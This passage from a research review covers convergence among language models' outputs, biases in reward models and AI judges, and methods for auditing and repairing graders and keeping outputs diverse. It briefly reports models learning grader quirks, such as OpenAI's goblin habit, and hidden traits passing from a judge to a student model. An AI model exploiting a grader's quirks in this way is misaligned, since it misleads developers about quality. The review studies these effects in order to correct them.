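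They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. For each model and query, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated queries had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from developers in different countries, averaged 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". In another test, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a query and selected the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would have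 come from one model.

Similarity between models matters to anyone who uses a second model to check or add to the first one's answers. Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the paper's co-authors, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) that convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". The study measured similarity in open-ended answers but did not test whether the models make the same mistakes.

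### How much of the similarity is convergence

Two answers to the same query share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be more alike than answers to unrelated queries even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they measured how similar answers to the same query are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

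The pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-query pairs were above 0.8, two to three times as many, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. The lowest average similarities between models, around 0.71, are about the same as the median for pairs with different ideas.

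The best-known example, metaphors about time, also looked different on closer analysis. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 of these metaphors from 25 models and saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models, the river appeared in 81%. The models had one strong default and many rare alternatives, which is closer to mode collapse than two clusters would be. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this example overstates the usual amount of repetition.

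The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has calculated the count to expect from 25 writers with ordinary differences in style.

Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might use it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. So the evidence supports some convergence between models but can't show that models are more alike than people would be. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents its evidence more cautiously, describing the clusters as visually prominent regions and the unrelated answers as only a guide to scale.

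### Graders on answers that people rate alike

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether graders recognise different answers as equally good. They collected 31,250 human judgements on responses to 50 of the queries, made up of 18,750 ratings of single responses from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons of two responses. Each response or pair received 25 judgements, enough to distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others dislike.

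The researchers compared the human judgements with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four AI judge set-ups. The table gives the rank correlation between human and automated preferences for five of the reward models and one judge. A correlation of 1 would mean that the grader ranked the pairs by strength of preference exactly as people did.

| Grader | All 500 pairs | 300 pairs people rated most alike in quality |
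|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron 70B Reward | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| QRM Gemma 2 27B | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, judging overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Correlations with the average human rating also fell for responses on which people disagreed. The Tülu reward model's correlation was 0.46 over all 750 individually rated responses and 0.32 over the 16% with the most disagreement. GPT-4o's fell from 0.43 to 0.37.

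Some of this decline would occur with any grader. When people rate two responses almost equally, much of the remaining difference depends on which 25 people rated them, and no grader can predict that. A response that divides opinion also can't have an average close to 1 or 5, which leaves less variation to explain. The low correlations across all 500 pairs are more worrying, because the full set includes clear differences in quality.

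Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that models trained on those scores learn to overvalue one of them. The closed-form optimum for KL-regularised training supports the second claim, because a small gap in reward can decide the default answer when the KL penalty is weak. But they did not train a model against any of these graders. A grader's weak correlation with human ratings also doesn't show which answers it favours, and random errors would not push many models towards the same conventional answer.

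The researchers also scored the same 500 pairs by perplexity under 56 language models. These scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 with human preferences, higher than most of the reward models achieved. If a higher score means more probable text, as the comparison with quality ratings implies, people tended to prefer the more typical response. That would agree with the HelpSteer result, though here too it is unclear how much of the preference reflects quality. Researchers could test the graders directly by checking whether the gap between a grader's scores for two similarly rated responses follows their difference in typicality.

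### How separate developers could arrive at one default

Each model's outputs can narrow without the models becoming more alike. Suppose developer A's reference policy produces joke 1 70% of the time and joke 2 30% of the time, while developer B's does the reverse. Each developer trains against a reward model that scores one joke 0.3 higher than the other. The closed-form optimum then gives these results.

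| Reward models | β | A tells joke 1 | B tells joke 1 | Chance that A and B tell the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| Both favour joke 1 | 1 | 76% | 37% | 43% |
| Both favour joke 1 | 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| A's favours joke 1, B's favours joke 2 | 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 4% |

In the last two rows, both models have nearly collapsed to one joke. Their jokes match only when their graders have the same preference, so convergence between different developers' models requires some common factor. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes, but leave the causal analysis to future work.

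Developers train on much of the same web text, so their base models probably learn many of the same common phrases and associations. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that gaps in this text are the initial cause of lost diversity and that models then amplify whatever dominates it. In a small case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually made the nurse in a love story a woman in a heterosexual relationship when the text did not specify the nurse's gender. This default is consistent with a stereotype in the training text, but a test of one post-trained model can't show where it came from. Comparing base models from several developers would be more informative. Models trained on much of the same text can still differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models favoured different kinds of value words before any instruction tuning.

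**Preference datasets.** Shared labels do make graders more alike. Training on the same comparisons narrowed the gap between those researchers' Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. The researchers didn't train policies against the two reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity would reach users. Dierking and colleagues' paired runs suggest that some of it could, since consistent labels were enough to reverse a model's default.

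A public reward model can carry one set of preferences into many training runs. These models are also less varied than their number suggests. Of the six that Jiang and colleagues tested, three are built on Llama 3.1 and three on Gemma 2, and two are versions of the same Skywork model. As the example with two jokes shows, a shared reward can give models with different starting habits the same default. But the largest developers rarely disclose their reward models, so the evidence for this route to convergence is stronger for open models than for the commercial ones in the study.

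Olmo 3 Think's outputs lost the most variety while it was learning from other models' examples. If several developers use the same model as a teacher, their models should move towards the same habits. A shared teacher could explain the phrases that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o have in common, but both models could also have learned them from ordinary advertising copy.

Developers who use the same few AI judges import the same preferences into training, including any preference for text from related models. Most of these preferences concern visible features, such as bold text or a particular phrase, which any developer's policy can learn to produce. A judge might also pass on preferences that nobody could see in the text.

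### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* with tasks unrelated to the trait. A small "student" model, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been either told it loved a certain animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. The student trained with GRPO for 80 steps and never saw anything the judge had written.

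Each run was paired with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite animal. After training, the researchers measured how much more probable each student made one animal's name than the other's when completing sentences about its preferences. The difference between the paired runs isolates the effect of the judge's trait from everything else that training changed.

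The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, type of judge, task and pair of animals. Two failed because the starting model broke the task's rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount after correction for the number of tests. Six of these 17 used only lists of numbers, which could not contain any letters of the animal's name.

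The trait passed to the student through small biases in the probabilities the judge assigned. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal also shifted the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers. Training on these scores changed the student's weights in a way that also happened to make the animal's name more probable. To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the students' outputs changed as much as before.

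The effects were small. The ratio between the two names' probabilities typically changed by about 7%, and the answers students gave hardly changed. With judges that favoured rude or harsh answers, some Qwen students moved towards those traits, but the choices implied by their probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

The results also limit how far this route can explain convergence between developers. Transfer was not reliable in any combination where the judge came from the other model family, or in any of 16 tests with 8B judges, half of them from the student's own family. The 8B judges still had the trait, but it raised the scores of different lists, and those lists did not move the student in the same direction. Hidden transfer is therefore most plausible when the judge is a copy of the model it judges. Small effects across families could have gone undetected, and larger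 students might behave differently.

The twins learned mostly the same things. The judge's score was almost perfectly correlated with the student's own log-probability for each list, so training pushed both twins towards outputs they were already likely to produce. In this experiment, the reward for typical text had a much larger effect than the hidden trait, partly because the judge scored probability directly, whereas an AI judge in ordinary training usually gives a rating.

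### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A grader can also make an unusual feature common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

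An internal analysis then found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which could by itself explain some of the difference.

To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure measures how often the preference appeared, not how strong it was. The outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward might not have responded to the words themselves.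 This matters little for training, since those outputs earned more reward either way.

The closed-form optimum shows how a rare feature can become common. Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's responses mention a goblin and that the reward is 0.5 higher for those responses than for the others. Their share rises to only about 0.16% at β = 1, but to about 13% at β = 0.1. A preference for typical text can't explain this increase, because goblins would be improbable under a base model for most requests. The policy only needs to produce the feature occasionally for the grader to be able to reward it.

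The habit also spread beyond the personality the reward was meant for. OpenAI tracked creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. Song and colleagues observed a similar spread between prompts in maths training.

Later models picked up the habit through their training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

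This inheritance can also make a feature that was unusual in one generation typical in the next. Once goblins are common in the fine-tuning data, they are more probable under the next reference policy, so the KL penalty no longer discourages them much. A reward model built on the new model might even score them higher because they are no longer unusual.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing the words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. This account is OpenAI's report on its own models, and it doesn't include a training run repeated without the Nerdy reward. The evidence that the reward was the original cause is still fairly strong, because the scores, the concentration in one personality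 and the rise during training all support it. The evidence that reused outputs caused the increase in GPT-5.5 is weaker, because OpenAI found the words in the data but did not report a comparison with a model trained on filtered data.

The goblin habit made successive OpenAI models resemble one another, but it probably made them less like their competitors. Independent graders with different quirks would likewise each give the models trained with them a recognisable habit. Many developers' models would converge on the same unusual feature only if the developers shared a grader that rewards it or trained on outputs that already contain it.

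## Auditing and repairing a grader

A training team can check a grader for these preferences before reinforcement learning begins, while the grader is still easy to change. The audit requires only some pairs of responses and a pool of samples from the starting policy. The team tests the grader on equally good responses, estimates how its scores depend on typicality, and then selects responses by score to roughly imitate training.

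### Pairs that differ in one feature

Each pair should contain two equally good responses that differ in a single feature. To test for typicality bias, the team can phrase the same content in a more and a less conventional way. To test for a format preference, it can add a list to one copy of a response. If the grader has a stored reference answer, one correct response can follow the reference's wording while the other makes the same points in different words. To test whether the grader favours a particular model's outputs, the team can have two models restate the same answer.

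In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to add a feature, such as jargon. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite each result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. This precaution matters especially for typicality, because a language model's rewrite is probably more typical than the original.

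One study tested how graders respond to length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of outputs per feature. The study measured skew, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the output with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the grader disagrees with the majority of the three people.

Skew is hard to interpret without knowing how often people prefer the same version. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

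Miscalibration is a poor measure for tied answers. If people are evenly divided, the majority of three votes is equally likely to favour either answer, so even an unbiased grader will disagree with it half the time. For pairs of equal quality, it is better to test whether skew differs from 50%.

The team also needs a standard of quality that doesn't share the bias being tested. If raters favour familiar text, a typical response that they rate equal to an unusual one is actually slightly worse. A grader that learned the same bias from them would choose each response half the time and pass the audit. Raters should check specific qualities, such as whether both versions make the same points correctly, rather than give an overall preference.

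### How many pairs the audit needs

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests four features with 200 pairs each and counts how often the grader gives the higher score to the version in the first column.

| Version | Times preferred | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More typical wording | 116 | 58% | 51% to 65% |
| With a list | 150 | 75% | 69% to 81% |
| Closer to the reference | 108 | 54% | 47% to 61% |
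| From the grader's own model family | 96 | 48% | 41% to 55% |

The standard error of a rate p from n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For typicality, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or 0.035. With only 50 pairs, the same 58% rate would have an interval of 44% to 72%, which is compatible with either no bias or a strong one.

The preference for lists is clear. The typicality result is less certain, because an unbiased grader would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, and the team ran four tests. The team should repeat that test on new pairs. The last two results don't rule out a small bias. The team would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

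The team should also record the average gap in score, because training with a weak KL penalty can make a model choose the higher-scoring kind of output almost every time, even when the gap is small.

An audit applies only to the grader the team tested. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model with the same settings, 15% to 19% of pairs changed order between runs. A team that retrains its reward model, even on the same data, should therefore repeat the audit.

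### Typicality with quality held fixed

Hand-made pairs cover only the rewordings that someone thought of. A regression can use ordinary responses from the policy instead. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, the team fits

Δr = a · Δt + b · Δq + c · Δℓ + e

Here Δr is the difference in the grader's scores, Δt the difference in average log-probability per token under a base model, Δq the difference in rated quality, Δℓ the difference in length, and e the remaining error. The coefficient a estimates the typicality bias. Taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes anything that affects all of them equally.

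Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team has 400 pairs and that the standard deviations of e and Δt are 1.2 and 0.6. The standard error of a is then about 1.2/(0.6 × √400), or 0.10. It is larger if typical responses also tend to be longer or better. An estimate of 0.25 would have an interval of 0.05 to 0.45, and halving its width would take 1,600 pairs.

More pairs won't correct for unreliable quality ratings, which may also have inflated the HelpSteer estimate. Averaging several people's ratings of each response reduces this problem.

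### Picking the best of N

For each prompt, the team can then sample, say, 20 batches of 16 responses from the starting policy and use the grader to pick the highest-scoring response in each batch. The team then compares these 20 picks with 20 random ones, one from each batch, using a measure such as collision probability.

Picking the highest-scoring response from each batch makes even a tiny, consistent grader preference visible. Suppose the policy tells ten equally good coffee jokes 10% of the time each, and the grader always scores the police-report joke slightly higher than the others. In batches of 16, that joke appears 81% of the time and is picked whenever it appears. The picks from two batches therefore match at least 66% of the time, compared with 10% for two random responses.

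The grader's picks may also be alike because good responses resemble one another, so the team should remove bad responses from the pool before selecting. Most of the sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. If collision probability rises by an average of 0.06 over 50 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the average rise is about 0.005 to 0.115.

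This test can miss narrowing that comes from the training process. If a checker gives every correct answer the same score and the team breaks ties at random, the picks will be as varied as the correct answers in the pool. But GRPO's sampling loop can still collapse a policy trained against that checker.

Teams that also use the grader to filter training data need a separate check, because filtering compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with and without a term that fits each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole pool were 0.12 points less helpful on a 0–4 scale than those selected by the model with the term.

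### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If the audit finds a bias, the team can retrain the reward model on data that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the Skywork preference data, on which all four of their reward models had trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, when only one response in a pair had that feature.

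Their repair starts with pairs in which neither response has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected response, and the preference label stays the same. A reward model fine-tuned on these pairs learns to reward the feature less, because it now appears in the rejected responses. The researchers mix in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to limit other changes in the model's behaviour.

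Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 points.

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The original models already matched people on structure and favoured sycophantic responses less often than people did, so reducing these preferences moved the models further from human judgement. With 100 rated pairs per feature, changes of four or five points are uncertain.

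The method tends to overcorrect because the feature always appears in the rejected response of the new pairs, so the grader learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. To make a grader ignore typicality, a team could add conventional phrasing to the preferred response as often as to the rejected one.

### Projecting a bias out of the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a trained reward model without retraining it. The model turns each response into a vector of activations, h, and a final layer turns h into a score. The researchers average h over examples with the feature, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replace h with

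h′ = h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p, an operation called null-space projection.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose h consists of a response's quality and its length, and the score is 1 × quality + 0.5 × length. If p points purely along length, the projection leaves 1 × quality, as intended. But if the longer examples used to find p were also better, p might be 0.6 along quality and 0.8 along length. The score then becomes 0.4 × quality − 0.3 × length, so the repair has removed more than half the weight on quality and turned a preference for long responses into a penalty.

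The examples must therefore hold quality fixed. For length, Fein and colleagues used correct solutions to school maths problems and longer rewrites of the same solutions. They measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one that was about as long as the concise correct solutions.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred, before → after | Verbose correct answer preferred, before → after |
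|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on verbose answers came from a preference for length. The fall to 46.6% means the repair worked. The newer models preferred shorter answers, and the projection removed most of that bias from two of the three in the table.

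For hedging, the direction p separates answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" from direct answers. Before the repair, hedging a correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, hedging changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model.

The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before repair and 69.3% to 70.1% afterwards. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss, but they use a margin of 5 points, and the top five models on the leaderboard all score within 5 points of each other.

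The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. On general requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They calculated a new direction for the general requests instead of reusing the one from maths, so a team may need a separate direction for each kind of prompt.

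### Why model style is harder to remove

People can change a response's length or hedging without changing its answer, and a single direction seems to capture much of how a reward model represents each. A model's style, by contrast, consists of habits in wording, structure and choice of content that vary with the prompt, so a direction that separates Llama's emails from Gemma's may not separate their maths solutions. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple global projection therefore cannot remove a reward model's sensitivity to style.

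They tested projection on another complex bias: reward models often favour an answer because it agrees with the user's suggestion. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model on one set of questions, projection cut the rate at which a wrong suggestion overturned a correct ranking from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion fixed a wrong ranking from 57.0% to 16.8%. The removed direction contained useful information as well as the bias, like the mixed direction in the two-dimensional example.

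What counts as conventional depends on the prompt, as it does for style, so a reward model's bias toward typical outputs may not lie along a single direction in its activations. But reward models are built on networks trained to predict text, so they might represent predictability mostly along one direction. A team could look for it by comparing activations for conventional and unconventional versions of the same content.

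### How corrections overshoot

A correction that helps one grader can harm another. Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model's preferred level of stated confidence matched the correctness of its choices. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, the projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but lowered it to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork's Llama 8B model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. The Llama model's original preference for confident wording contained more useful information than the Qwen model's, and the projection removed that information.

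The right correction can also differ between tasks. The length repair raised the newer models' scores for long responses, because these models had penalised verbose maths solutions. But on RewardBench 2, Allen AI's model already tended to score longer responses higher, and the repair raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as undoing an earlier overcorrection, but it could also be a new length bias, depending on how much better the longer responses are.

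Removing one bias may strengthen another. Fein and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Lamparth and colleagues argue that repairs aimed at a single feature redirect optimisation towards other features. A team should therefore repeat the whole audit after any repair.

### Resetting neurons during scoring

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change individual neurons while the reward model is scoring. They look for neurons whose activations correlate with length, the number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt. They set those neurons to their median values so that they can't contribute to a difference in score. The method changes fewer than 2% of neurons, most of them in the early layers.

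The table compares this with two older corrections for length, using the reward model FsfairX and the benchmark RM-Bench. The better response has richer formatting than the worse one in the easy pairs, and plainer formatting in the hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
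| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Resetting neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that part. It left overall accuracy unchanged but reversed the bias, so the grader did much better when the good response was plain. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the reversal. Resetting neurons avoided this problem but had almost no effect on this reward model. With a second reward model, it raised accuracy on hard pairs from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered it on easy pairs by half a percentage point.

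Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on preference pairs labelled by the reward models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct with labels from FsfairX, resetting neurons raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 49.7% to 51.2%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. The fixed length penalty gave a higher length-adjusted rate (44.0%) but a lower unadjusted rate (46.9%).

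### BiasReducer and its test in policy training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only w, the weights of the final layer that turns activations into a score. They cover seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small auxiliary network learns to detect each one from measured differences between responses and, for most features, from controlled rewrites. For each feature, they find the direction C in which activations vary with it and change the weights to

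w′ = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C

At λ = 1, the score no longer has a linear correlation with the detected feature on the training data. Values above 1 correct more strongly. For each feature, the method chooses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than 2 points. On a new dataset, it applies up to four edits, choosing the features that most influence the scores there. This step doesn't require preference labels for the new dataset.

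Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The first two benchmarks can't detect overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people rejected the longer response, so a grader that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The 2-point limit gives some protection but still allows aggressive edits. Mistral-7B, one of the reward models, gained 31 points on Arena-StyleConflict at the chosen strength, compared with 21.5 at λ = 1, which suggests that the method had gone past zero correlation.

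Liu and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original Mistral-7B and the other using the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
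| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The paired runs differed only in the grader. Qwen's responses grew by 57 words with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one, so the edit prevented about 80% of the growth. That figure overstates how much of the growth the original bias explains if the edited reward model had begun to favour short responses. Llama's responses became shorter than before training, which fits that possibility.

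### Repairs for graders that use a reference

A team can test a reference-based grader by swapping the reference. It scores two correct answers, A and B, first with a reference that resembles A and then with one that resembles B. If A leads by 0.3 with the first reference and trails by 0.1 with the second, resemblance to the reference accounts for a difference of about 0.2, and A leads by about 0.1 for other reasons.

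Storing several references may reduce this effect, but the result depends on how the grader combines them. Suppose three references take different approaches. An answer that closely follows one of them scores 1.0 against it and 0.4 against each of the others, while a generic answer scores 0.65 against all three. Taking the best match favours the first answer, by 1.0 to 0.65, but averaging favours the generic one, by 0.65 to 0.60, and could therefore strengthen a preference for typical answers.

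The model that writes the references can also affect the results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this for references used as baselines in data selection. Replacing a mixed set of twelve references with six from Qwen alone lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.03 to 0.09 points. Adding six from a third model family to the original twelve made little difference. These findings might not apply to graders that compare answers directly with references.

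Another option is to hide the reference from the judge. A separate model could list the facts a correct answer needs, and the judge would see only that list. The reference's phrasing could no longer affect the grade directly, but its particular choices still could, as in the sodium bicarbonate rubric.

A panel of judges from different model families should weaken preferences specific to one judge. If three judges have independent biases of similar size, the bias of their average is typically about 58% as large (1/√3). Averaging does not reduce a preference that all three share, and typicality bias may well be shared. The team should therefore use the typicality pairs to test the panel's combined score as well as each judge.

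### From a better grader to a more varied policy

A partial repair may not restore noticeable variety. Suppose it cuts the score gap between two tied answers from 0.4 to 0.1, and the reference policy gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, the odds between them at the optimum fall from 55 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, so users would regularly see both. At β = 0.01, the odds fall from about 10¹⁷ to 1 to 22,000 to 1, and the policy still gives practically the same answer every time.

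Nor does higher accuracy necessarily bring more variety, as Zou and colleagues' experiment with technical proposals showed.

Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. tested repaired graders but did not train policies against them. The policy results from Shinoda et al. and the GRPO comparison by Liu et al. cover the quality and style of responses, not how varied they are. A policy that has stopped padding its answers may give more varied ones, or it may just have a shorter default. Researchers could find out by repeating the GRPO comparison with many responses per prompt and counting the distinct good ones. None of these four studies corrected for typicality, so testing typicality bias would also require a repair that targets it.

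## Training and sampling methods that keep several good answers

Developers can also keep the same grader and change how training uses its scores. Preference matching, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization and differential smoothing do this by favouring responses that the policy rarely gives. Other methods compare several responses to the same prompt and favour good ones that differ from the rest. Users who can't retrain a model can change the prompt or the sampling settings.

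### Training on the rarest good response

DPO usually takes the highest-scoring of several sampled responses as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective but choose the pairs differently:

1. Sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form a good group from the responses near the top of the range of scores, and a poor group from those near the bottom. A setting, ρ, determines how near. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the good group has scores of at least 7 and the poor group has scores of at most 3.
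3. Take the most unusual response in the good group as the preferred one and the most common response in the poor group as the rejected one.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO.

At ρ = 0 this is ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made up of words rare in the pool, or rated as different by another language model.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to give a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. For 10,000 attempts, the table shows the number of distinct values as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

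| Model | Distinct values | Correctly formatted | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| After online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| After online DivPO, using word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.140 |

The 45.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between DivPO and DPO. The improvement over the starting model is larger than it appears in the table. That model produced less than half as many valid outputs, and larger samples contain more repeats. However, the training reward checked only the format, so an invented city would have received the full reward.

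The researchers also trained the model to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and had a 6.4% lower reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

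The advantage was much smaller in whole stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the DivPO lists led to only 15% more distinct words than the DPO lists, with a 2.3% lower reward. The advantage was bound to shrink somewhat, since any two paragraphs share words such as "the", but the 74.6% figure is a poor guide to how varied finished stories would be.

### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

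Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build variety into the reward itself. Their method, Darling, samples eight responses to a prompt and calculates how many of the others each one differs from:

D(yᵢ) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

r′(x, yᵢ) = r(x, yᵢ) · D(yᵢ)

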